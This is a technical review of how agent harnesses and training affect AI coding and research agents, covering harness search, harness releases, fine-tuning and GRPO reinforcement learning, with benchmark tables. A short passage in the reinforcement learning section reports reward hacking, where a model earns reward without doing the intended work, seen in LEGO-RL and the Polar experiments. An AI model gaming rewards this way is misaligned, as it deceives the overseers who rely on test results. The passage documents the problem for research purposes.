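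A simple model explains why large changes in behaviour can have small effects on success. Suppose an agent can approach a task in two ways, A and B, which succeed with probabilities s_A and s_B. If a module raises the share of runs that use approach A by Δp, and affects success in no other way, the change in the pass rate is:

Δs = Δp × (s_A − s_B)

If a plan moves 90% of runs from approach B to approach A, and A succeeds 2 percentage points more often, the pass rate rises by only 1.8 points, which is too little to detect without many reruns. The module raises the pass rate more when the agent's usual approach is much worse than the one the module encourages.

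Comparisons of behaviour and success are also somewhat uneven, because researchers can measure behaviour immediately after an intervention, as with the first lookup after a plan, while success depends on everything that happens afterwards. Some behaviour is also stable. For instance, models still edited mostly the same files after a harness swap. In many of these experiments, modules did change behaviour more than success, but this isn't a general law.

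A module is more likely to raise success if it supplies information that the agent can't otherwise get. The biology agents completed fewer tasks without documentation that their model hadn't learned well enough. Stored notes help a coding agent less, because it can usually look things up again. The information also has to be relevant, and the agent has to act on it, which agents rarely did in the SWE-bench memory experiments.

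Efficiency can turn into success when a limit would otherwise stop the agent. Context management raised pass rates in small windows for that reason, as Fan and colleagues found, and a time limit decided the GIMP task. The Default Trap study by Li and colleagues shows how the budget can affect a comparison. For Gemini on the Airline tasks, they counted the share of runs that had succeeded after a given number of model responses:

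| | No plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 responses | 7.7% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| After 20 responses | 30.8% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| At the end of the run | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |

After ten responses, plan B appears twice as good as no plan, but after twenty it is slightly behind. Both comparisons are based on only a few successes. At ten responses, plan B had succeeded in 6 of 39 runs and no plan in 3. The runs also had a budget of 60 responses, and an agent that knew it had only ten might have worked differently.

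Some benchmarks also score behaviour directly. The total score in the single-cell benchmark includes efficiency as well as task completion, so a plan that saves rounds can raise the total even if the agent completes no more tasks. The marks for conduct in Harness-Bench have a similar effect. A developer comparing modules on such benchmarks needs the completion rate and the process marks separately, because a higher total could mean that the agent finished more work or that it did the same work more tidily.

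## Harnesses improved by automated search and by new releases

Because the effect of a module is hard to predict, some researchers let a program try many changes to a harness and keep the ones that raise the score, while the model's weights stay fixed. These researchers have reported gains of several percentage points. Developers also release new versions of their harnesses constantly, but 35 successive releases of one coding harness brought no significant gain when the model was held fixed.

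### The search loop

In ADAS, which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune published in 2024, a model programmed new agents by building on its earlier ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, a coding agent rewrote its own code. *Meta-Harness* describes a newer system that keeps the full record of every harness it has tried:

1. The search program runs a few starting harnesses on a set of tasks and saves their code, scores and trajectories to disk.
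2. A coding agent, called the proposer, searches these files for the causes of failures.
3. The proposer writes one or more new harnesses.
4. The program tests each working harness on the same tasks with the same model, and saves the results alongside the others.
5. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program returns the best harnesses, weighing accuracy against cost where both matter.

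The model's weights stay fixed in this loop, whereas *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) tunes weights and harness together. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds, with Claude Code and Opus 4.6 as the proposer. Letting the proposer read saved trajectories seems to produce better harnesses. On a text-classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% when the proposer could read them, 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it saw code, scores and written summaries.

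One search run on Terminal-Bench 2.0 started from the Terminus-Kira harness, which scored 64.4% in that run. The first two proposals each combined a bug fix with a new prompt about cleaning up files, and they lowered the score by 5.6 and 6.7 points. Because both included the new prompt, the proposer removed it, which cut the loss to 1.1 points. After three more failures, it left the control loop unchanged and added a shell command that runs before the first model call. The command lists the available files, programming languages and package managers, so the model doesn't spend its first few turns looking for them. This was the best version in the run. The final harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-Kira on the public leaderboard.

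Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, added a test of the reasoning behind each edit. Their starting harness had only a shell. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks twice, a second agent wrote a report on each task, and a third edited the harness. The third agent also listed the tasks it expected each edit to fix and those it might break. The program compared these predictions with the next round's results and undid edits that hadn't worked. After ten rounds, or about 32 hours, the best version solved 77.0% of the tasks, up from 69.7% for the starting harness.

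About a third of the fixes the editing agent predicted came true, roughly five times the rate expected by chance. Its predictions of damage were right only 11.8% of the time, about twice the chance rate. The agent could often tell why a change would help but rarely what else it would break, so the loop depended on testing every edit.

Lin and colleagues also added parts of the final harness to the starting harness, each by itself. Long-term memory raised the pass rate to 75.3%, the new tools to 73.0%, and extra code that checks the agent's work to 71.9%. The new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues suggest that several parts triggered the same final checks, which wasted turns on long tasks.

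### Luck, new tasks and new models

The best result of a search is probably partly luck, as in Liu's sweep of module subsets. Lin and colleagues' gain from 69.7% to 77.0% is a rise from 124 to 137 successes in 178 attempts. If rerun noise is similar to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, a score from 178 attempts has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best of ten equally good harnesses would then score almost 4 points above their true average. The 1.7-point lead in *Meta-Harness* is even less certain, since it amounts to one or two tasks.

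Both teams also used the same 89 tasks to search for a better harness and to score it. *Meta-Harness* argues that the benchmark is too small to split, and its team checked the harness code for text copied from particular tasks. That check would catch a memorised answer, but not a time limit or advice that happens to suit these tasks.

Results with other models suggest that the gain wasn't only luck. When Lin and colleagues ran the finished harness with three models from other developers, pass rates were 5.1 to 10.1 points higher than with the starting harness. They hadn't used those models' scores to choose the harness. But the tasks were the same 89, so the harness could be fitted to them. On SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, though the harness used 12% fewer tokens.

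*Meta-Harness* has better evidence of gains on new tasks outside agentic coding. On nine text-classification datasets not used in the search, its harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed one. On 200 new maths problems, a harness that retrieves similar solved problems raised accuracy by 4.7 points over no retrieval, but by only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search. These harnesses mainly select examples for a prompt, so the results provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

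Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the method of Lin and colleagues on new tasks in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026). They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the starting harness and the evolved one each solved 63.2% of the test tasks.

That result is weaker than it looks, because a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed with 34 tasks, two runs and three models. Wang and colleagues also ran a reduced version of the method, with five rounds instead of ten and one attempt per task instead of two. They turned off a step that gathers ideas from public coding agents, because it might import solutions already fitted to the benchmark. The newer *HarnessFlow* (2026) adopts part of their approach. It hides the test tasks from the search and compares its method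 with *Meta-Harness*, allowing each 15 candidate harnesses.

### Sampling more attempts instead

A harness search makes many attempts at each task, which a developer could instead use to solve the tasks directly. The control experiment in *Meta-Harness* doesn't test this alternative, because it samples more harnesses rather than more attempts at a task. Wang and colleagues compared several ways to use five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, without letting the agent see the benchmark's tests.

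| Use of the budget | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness, for comparison | 68.2% |
| Five separate attempts, with the model choosing one | 72.3% |
| Five attempts in a row, each revising the last | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of revising one harness for all tasks | 67.4% |
| Five rounds of revising a separate harness for each task | 71.8% |

Simple sampling did best, reaching 82.0% when the agent could use the tests to pick a successful attempt. The harness search reached 79.0% if a success in any round counted, but only 69.7% for a single attempt in the chosen harness. Most of its benefit therefore came from having several tries.

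An equal budget is a harsh standard for search if people will use the harness for a long time, because sampling takes five times as much compute on every future task, while the search runs only once. But a developer recovers the compute spent on the search only if the harness also helps on new tasks, and the 34-task test showed no sign that it did.

Revising the harness worked much better in long, unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues let the agent change its memory, skills and tools while it played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. With a limit of 2,000 actions, this raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. Changing only the memory gave 59.3 and 25.9, so more than half of each gain came from also changing the skills and tools. One tool the agents wrote compares successive frames of a game. The agent adapted each harness to a single game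 using feedback from that game, so the gains don't show that search can produce a better harness for other tasks.

### The optimising model and the starting point

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, measured how well different models carry out the search. The optimiser is a model working in a coding harness such as Claude Code. It receives a simple agent to improve and a limited number of test runs, and it never sees the final test tasks. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

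g = (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting agent's score and s₁ is the improved agent's. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the starting agent scored 0.341. Claude Opus 5, working in OpenCode, achieved a gain of 0.63, so the improved agent scored about 0.76.

The first version of the study covered 111 runs. Switching the optimising model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, while switching its coding harness changed it by 0.079. A model's native harness beat OpenCode in only 9 of 20 comparisons. The models ranged from Opus 5 to the much weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which helps explain why the choice of model mattered more. An expanded version, with 180 runs in its main comparison, reliably distinguished seven of the ten pairs of models.

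*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found much smaller differences between optimisers. Changing which of seven models updated the harness changed the results by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, while the models that did the tasks differed by up to 36 points. The starting harness may partly explain the disagreement, because a good optimiser has little advantage when there is little left to improve. Ursekar and colleagues tested this by starting the search from weaker and stronger harnesses. The table shows their results in percentage points, averaged over five optimising models and three coding harnesses for each.

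| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | non-working stub | 0% | 31 |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 9 |
| GAIA | working research agent | 59.6% | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench | non-working stub | 0% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench | simple shell loop | 24.1% | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 1 |

The gains nearly disappeared with the strongest starting harnesses, and on Terminal-Bench the differences between optimisers nearly disappeared too. OpenCode still had a lot of room to improve on that benchmark. Its standard version scored 60.7%, but the search used a slower build that timed out on 45 of 111 attempts. The optimisers did not recover most of that loss, though they may not have been able to change whatever made the build slow.

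The improved harnesses also lost much of their advantage with other models. On OfficeQA, the gains from the harnesses that Opus 5 produced were 0.60 to 0.67 with the model used in the search, 0.44 to 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1, and only 0.11 to 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary harness development affects a fixed model's performance. They ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt.

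The average pass rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend over time (p = 0.231). But token use rose by 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe this as nearly double. Later releases had longer prompts and took 18% more turns.

Pass rates for single releases ranged from 23% to 39%, but much of that range could be chance. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for a release's average. With that much random variation, the pass rates of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points, and the study could have missed a real improvement of about 3 points over the whole series.

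The increase in token use is much clearer. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, which came out a day apart, tokens per task rose by 52% while the pass rate stayed at 26%. The new version introduced rewritten search tools and a different format for tool results. Both changes passed all the project's automated checks, which test whether the code works but not how well the agent performs.

### Why search finds gains that releases miss

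An automated search tests every change to the harness on the tasks it is meant to improve, and can discard the change if the score falls. Releases also serve other purposes, so Qwen Code's developers added features such as a translated interface, which users may value but can't help the model fix a bug in Django.

The starting points also differ. Lin and colleagues began with a single shell tool, while Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, which was already a full harness. The results from HarnessOpt-Bench suggest that automated search might also have improved such a mature harness only a little.

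Some of the contrast comes from how researchers report the results. They report the best version a search finds, while users of a product usually get the latest one. The best of the 35 Qwen Code releases has a pass rate of 39%, 8.5 points above the average. Reported alone, that would look like a bigger success than the 7.3-point gain from ten rounds of search, even though the releases show no clear improvement.

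Testing every release as an automated search does would take many runs. Given the noise in the Qwen Code study, detecting a 2-point drop in the pass rate with 80% power would take about 48 runs of the 50 tasks, or 2,400 attempts, for each version. Qwen Code put out about ten releases a week, including previews. A 52% jump in token use should be detectable in far fewer runs.

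## Training models to act as agents

Agent training changes a model's weights, unlike searching for a better harness or adopting a new release. Developers can continue pre-training on records of actions, fine-tune on successful trajectories, or use reinforcement learning. Models trained in these ways often solve many more tasks, but part of the improvement can disappear in a different harness.

### Continued pre-training on action data

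Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text. Continued pre-training, also called mid-training, keeps this objective and adds text that records actions and their results. The training software adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log π_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and π_θ is the model's probability for that token given the earlier ones. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that count towards the loss and 0 for the rest. In pre-training, every token normally counts. If a record contains a command to run tests, followed by the output "3 failed", the model learns to predict both, so it is trained to choose actions and to anticipate their results.

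Su and colleagues built such a corpus for AgentFounder, a model for web research. It combines web text filtered for accuracy, Wikipedia, records of earlier tool calls with the pages they returned, and trajectories discarded from earlier rounds of post-training. The discarded trajectories still show what a search returned, even if they may be poor examples to imitate. The team then fine-tuned the pre-trained model with three different recipes to test whether the extra pre-training helps regardless of the fine-tuning that follows. Qin and colleagues' tests of checkpoints suggest that extra pre-training of this kind can raise the pass rate considerably, though the stage they tested also lengthened the context.

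Continued pre-training is usually one step in a longer training process. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer StepFun. StepFun pre-trained the model on 17.2 trillion tokens, then used synthetic data to strengthen its reasoning and agent skills, and extended its context window to 128,000 tokens in the same stage. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed. The model's score of 51.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflects all these stages.

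### Fine-tuning on successful trajectories

Fine-tuning gives the model complete examples of successful work:

1. A capable model, called the teacher, attempts many tasks in a harness.
2. Tests check each result, and the developer discards the trajectories that failed.
3. The developer trains another model, the student, to predict the teacher's output in the remaining trajectories.

The loss is the same as in pre-training, except that a mask usually excludes tool results. The student model learns to write the command that runs the tests, but isn't trained to predict output such as "3 failed".

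Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected one such data set with NVIDIA's Polar software. Polar sits between a harness and its model and records the tokens they exchange, so developers can gather training data without modifying the harness. The team ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in the harness Pi on 1,638 software tasks. They kept the 504 trajectories whose patches made the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

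This filter favours easy projects. Tasks from the Python library moto made up about a fifth of the attempts but more than a third of the accepted trajectories, while the share from the data library pandas fell from 29% to 19%. The filter also checks only the final patch, so the student learns to imitate any wasted or mistaken steps in the accepted trajectories, which averaged 51 model turns.

### Reinforcement learning from task outcomes

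In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including the failures. Many teams use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each task, the training software does the following:

1. It runs the current model several times in the harness.
2. It gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
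3. It calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how the reward compares with the group's average.
4. It makes the model's output in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and its output in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes have a stronger influence.

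Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, write out the quantity that the fourth step maximises for each token the model produced:

min(ρₜAᵢ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)Aᵢ) − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Clipping this ratio limits how far a single batch of attempts can move the model, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model. All tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so when an attempt succeeds, the update also reinforces any useless commands in it.

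If all eight attempts at a task succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Making training tasks easier can therefore reduce what the model learns, as Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, written advice while training it with GRPO, then removed the advice for the final test. Advice that named the code to change raised success during training, but only 39.0% of the groups of attempts then contained both successes and failures. The attempts were also 41% shorter than without advice, partly because the model could skip searching for the bug.

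When tested without that advice, the model trained with it solved 45.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with no advice. A model trained with advice that explained a repair strategy but named no code solved 52.2%, and 46.5% of its groups were mixed. The team trained each version only once, so the 2.4-point loss from the first kind of advice could be chance. The 52.2% result is more interesting because text that the harness supplied during training seems to have left a lasting improvement in the weights.

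The reward can also be wrong. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three unmodified coding harnesses, attributes this to crashes in the test environment and to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing the intended work. The Polar team saw reward hacking when they split each trajectory into separate model calls and gave every call the reward for the whole attempt. Joining the calls back into longer records also cut the time for three training steps from 190 minutes to 35.

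### Gains with the model and harness fixed

An experimenter can measure what training adds by testing a model in the same harness before and after training. The table gives such results on SWE-bench Verified as percentages. The first two rows come from *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), the next three from *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from the Polar team and Tang and colleagues.

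| Training added | Model | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by Nebius | Qwen3-30B-A3B | OpenHands | 25.2 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 576 trajectories | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Claude Code | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | SWE-agent | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SWE-agent | 7.8 | 12.4 |
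| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on Claude's trajectories | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SWE-agent | 13.4 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3.5-4B | Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen3.5-9B | mini-SWE-agent | 42.2 | 47.8 |

Most of the starting models had already been through their developer's own post-training, so the "before" scores may already reflect some agent training. The gains measure what one more round of training added.

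Yuan and colleagues separate the effects of the last two stages most clearly. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B models on 5,000 successful trajectories from a 32B teacher, tested them, then applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks and tested them again. They also repeated the procedure with a different way of isolating the tasks from one another. Reinforcement learning added 3.4, 4.6 and 3.0 points in the first version and 3.4, 4.8 and 3.4 in the second. Because the two sets of gains are so similar, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

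The choice of fine-tuning data mattered at least as much. The two 7B models in the table share the same base model, but the one fine-tuned on Claude's trajectories scored 5.6 points higher before reinforcement learning, which didn't close the gap.

Not every training run helps. Le and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on trajectories from four harnesses. The better of their two main versions scored only 0.77 points higher than the fine-tuned model, with a 99% interval from −0.21 to 1.75. The trajectories were fixed and covered just 183 tasks, whereas in standard GRPO the model keeps making new attempts as it improves. The model's pass rates were also only about 6%, so it had few successes to learn from.

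In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compared the effects of training and harness improvements by running versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. In the same basic harness, the raw pre-trained model solved 5% and OpenAI's post-trained release of June 2023 solved 30%. METR then improved the harness with OpenAI's chat format, more tools, and a second model that chose among eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

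That comparison favours training somewhat. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and more effort could have improved its results. OpenAI's post-training also taught GPT-4 to follow instructions in general, so the 25 points aren't all due to agent training. But METR had used 8,947 human ratings to train the model that chose among actions, so some of the harness gain came from training too.

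### What the fine-tuned model learned

In their fine-tuning experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues also tried to find out what the student model learned from the 576 trajectories. In each trajectory, the teacher, GLM-4.7, first explored the code and wrote a plan in Claude Code, then carried it out. The team trained one student on both phases and another on the planning phase alone. The original model solved 42.8% of tasks. The student trained on both phases solved 52.8%, and the one trained only on planning solved 53.8%, although its training data contained no repairs.

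Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the planning-only student learned how the harness breaks down work and orders tool calls, which they call implicit planning. A simpler possibility is that the student mainly learned to use Claude Code's tools. The planning phase averaged about 25 model turns per task, many of which would have involved reading and searching files. Training a student on ordinary trajectories without a planning phase would help to separate the two explanations.

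Writing an explicit plan before starting raised the score of the student trained on both phases by 3.0 points and lowered the score of the student trained only on planning by 0.6. The original model gained 5.4 points from its own plan and 15.0 from a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing its plan, so it may have found the bug and worked out the fix. Much of the 15-point gain could therefore come from a stronger model doing part of the task.

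### A team of agents trained together

Training can also depend on how the harness divides the work. *Ablation Studies*, a documentation page for the open-source training system PettingLLMs, reports tests of Qwen3-1.7B on a path-planning task called Plan-Path. In the team version, two agents with different roles work on the same problem.

| Training | How the agents ran | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
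| None | One agent | 5.0% |
| Tool role, trained alone | One agent | 11.0% |
| Code role, trained alone | One agent | 14.5% |
| Trained alone | Team | 16.0% |
| Trained as a team | Team | 96.0% |
| Trained as a team, then roles swapped | Team | 6.0% |

A team of two separately trained agents scored only 1.5 points higher than the better agent alone. Training them as a team added another 80 points, bringing accuracy to 96%. When the experimenters swapped the two roles' weights, accuracy fell to 6%, about the same as a single untrained agent. The harness and both sets of weights were unchanged, so the 96% depended on each role using the weights trained for it.

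The table lacks two useful combinations, an untrained team and an agent that trained in a team but works alone. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing the system, reports that untrained teams generally did better than single untrained agents. The team structure alone may therefore contribute more than the 1.5 points suggest.

Training a team of agents requires a change to GRPO, because its advantage formula compares attempts that began with the same prompt. Suppose one agent writes code and another writes tests for it. From the second turn on, the coder's prompt contains its earlier code and the tester's tests. These differ between attempts, so the attempts are no longer comparable. Zhao and colleagues solve this by sampling four replies from an agent at each turn, calculating advantages within those four, and continuing from the best one.

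The coder earns a reward when its program passes a trusted set of tests, and the tester earns one when a correct reference program passes its tests. They also share a reward for the team's result. Each agent practises with the other's output, which separate training can't provide.

Plan-Path is an extreme case. With the same model on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, team training beat single-agent reinforcement learning by about 5 points. PettingLLMs also gives no uncertainty intervals, though the fall from 96% to 6% is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

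### Moving a trained model to another harness

A model might learn general skills, such as finding the cause of a bug, or habits that work only in the harness where it trained. Thangarajah and colleagues tested this in four harnesses, using four fine-tuned models and the two models they started from. The table gives their pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
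|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Nebius's model, trained on OpenHands trajectories, lost 29 points when it moved to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, also trained in OpenHands, lost 44 points in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so most attempts contained no usable action. Better format conversion might recover much of that loss.

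Thangarajah and colleagues blame fine-tuning for these losses, because the original models' scores vary less across harnesses (by 21.0 and 13.6 points) than those of the fine-tuned models (by 27.8 to 44.2 points). But a model with a low score has fewer points to lose. The original Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score when it moved to mini-SWE-agent, more than the three models fine-tuned from it, which lost 29%, 51% and 69%. Nebius's model fits the explanation better, since it lost 59% while its original lost 44%.

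The losses are also measured from a high score in OpenHands. In the other three harnesses, the fine-tuned models scored higher than the original models in 11 of 12 results, and the only exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode. Nebius's model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Some of the skill it gained was therefore general, and some was specific to OpenHands. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, which may have used more favourable settings, so the true losses could be smaller.

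The team's own fine-tuned model shows the same mixture. Training in Claude Code raised its score there by 10.0 points, but by only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, and the OpenCode gain is small enough to be noise between runs. Training also reversed the ranking of Claude Code and OpenCode. The model scored 42.8% in Claude Code and 46.0% in OpenCode before training, and 52.8% and 47.6% after.

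A model can also end up running in a changed version of the harness it trained in, because developers update harnesses much faster than they retrain models, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues point out. In a newer release of Claude Code, the fine-tuned model scored 54.6%, slightly above its score in the version used for training. This result is reassuring about moderate updates, but the original model wasn't tested in the newer release, so the score may partly reflect a better harness.

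There is only weak evidence that training in several harnesses helps a model perform well across harnesses. Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in many formats and did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code, but it scored only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego was trained only on OpenHands trajectories and scored 37.6% in mini-SWE-agent. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether training on more formats helps.

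In a controlled test, Le and colleagues trained a model on trajectories from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent, then tested it in a simple fifth harness. They also compared forming a separate GRPO group for each harness with combining the harnesses in one group. If every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and fails in Aider, all advantages are zero with separate groups. In a combined group, the OpenHands attempts get positive advantages and the Aider attempts negative ones, so the model learns from the difference but may also learn habits that suit only OpenHands.

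In the fifth harness, training with separate groups changed the pass rate by −0.03 points and training with combined groups by +0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. Training had added less than a point in the four familiar harnesses, so there was hardly any gain to transfer. In this experiment, the harness affected the pass rate much more than training did. Averaged over all versions of the model, the pass rate was 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands. The harness also had a much larger effect than training on how often the model searched, edited and tested.

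Training agents in richer harnesses may help. Li and colleagues' study of the fit between models and harnesses cites work by Kim and colleagues in which agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when the available tools changed.

### Dividing credit between training and harness

The Polar experiments show why training and harness are hard to treat as separate causes. Xu and colleagues started from the same Qwen3.5-4B four times and trained it with GRPO in a different harness each time, using the same 293 tasks. They then tested each trained model in the harness where it had trained. The pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent, were:

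| | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

The model gained most in Codex, where the tools and the way of submitting a patch were unfamiliar to it. In Qwen Code, which the model's own developer makes, it gained 0.6 points, well within the noise between reruns. The model started almost as high in Pi as in Qwen Code but gained 6.2 points there, so familiarity doesn't explain everything. The average gain of 8.6 points isn't typical of any of the four harnesses.

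Consider a developer who begins with the untrained model in Codex, at 3.8%, and ends with the Pi-trained model in Pi, at 40.4%. How much of the 36.6-point gain is due to training depends on the order of the two changes:

- Training first adds 22.6 points in Codex. Moving to Pi, with weights trained there, adds another 14.0.
- Moving to Pi first adds 30.4 points. Training there adds another 6.2.

Training gets credit for 22.6 points or 6.2, depending on whether training or the harness change is counted first. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 14.4 points to training and 22.2 to the harness. This calculation treats training as a single change, but training in Codex and training in Pi produced different weights. Xu and colleagues didn't report how the Codex-trained model performs in Pi, so some of its 22.6-point gain may be general skill that would carry over.

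The same problem affects experiments that seem to change only the harness, such as the one that removed Nemotron 30B's familiar tools. Using the developer's own harness does not reliably solve this, since Arjmandi found no clear average advantage for native harnesses. It is best to specify the harness when reporting the effect of training, and the model weights when reporting the effect of a harness.

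### Tuning weights and harness together

If the two depend on each other, a developer can try to improve both at once. Chen (2026), in *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization*, writes the goal as:

max over θ and H of J(θ, H) = E[R(τ)]

Here J is the average reward R over the trajectories τ that a model with weights θ produces in harness H. Ordinary agent training changes θ and keeps H fixed, while harness search does the opposite.

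Tang and colleagues alternate between the two in a method called HarnessAdapt-RL:

1. The current model attempts training tasks in the current harness, which starts as mini-SWE-agent.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the trajectories and proposes new tools or automatic feedback messages.
3. The training software runs the old and new harnesses with the same model. It keeps the change only if it raises the pass rate or the share of attempts usable for GRPO, without lowering either.
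4. The model trains with GRPO in the chosen harness, and its new trajectories guide later proposals.

Different changes helped at different stages of training. Early changes limited the length of tool outputs and made edits less likely to fail. Later in training, the model began to run fewer tests, even though it had a testing tool and was reminded to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol then changed the tool that prepares a patch to run the related tests automatically.

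The jointly trained agent solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.8% after GRPO in mini-SWE-agent alone. Part of that 9.8-point difference came from the written advice that both the joint method and the 52.2% model received during training. A fairer comparison uses the 52.2% model and tests both sets of weights in both harnesses:

| | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
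| Weights trained in the original harness | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Weights trained as the harness changed | 52.8% | 57.6% |

The evolved harness added 2.0 points to the first set of weights and 4.8 to the second, jointly trained set. In the original harness, the jointly trained weights were only 0.6 points ahead, so almost all of their advantage depended on the new tools. The evolved harness also helped the jointly trained weights more on two other benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant when Tang and colleagues combined all three benchmarks.

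Tuning the model and harness together may matter less than finding a good harness. A fresh copy of the model scored 56.8% when the team trained it in the finished harness, which they kept fixed. When they instead evolved the harness with the untrained model and then trained the model, it scored 55.2%, 2.4 points below joint tuning. The team trained each version only once, and repeating the final tests three times doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs. All these results come from one 9-billion-parameter model and one kind of task, software repair.

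Chen's own test is far smaller. It covers six tasks from SWE-bench Verified and runs the two kinds of tuning only separately. The agent solved all six tasks during weight training and four during harness tuning. The harness run produced its only accepted edit, a change to the system prompt, after all six attempts had finished. The four successes therefore came from the original harness, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether the edit helped.

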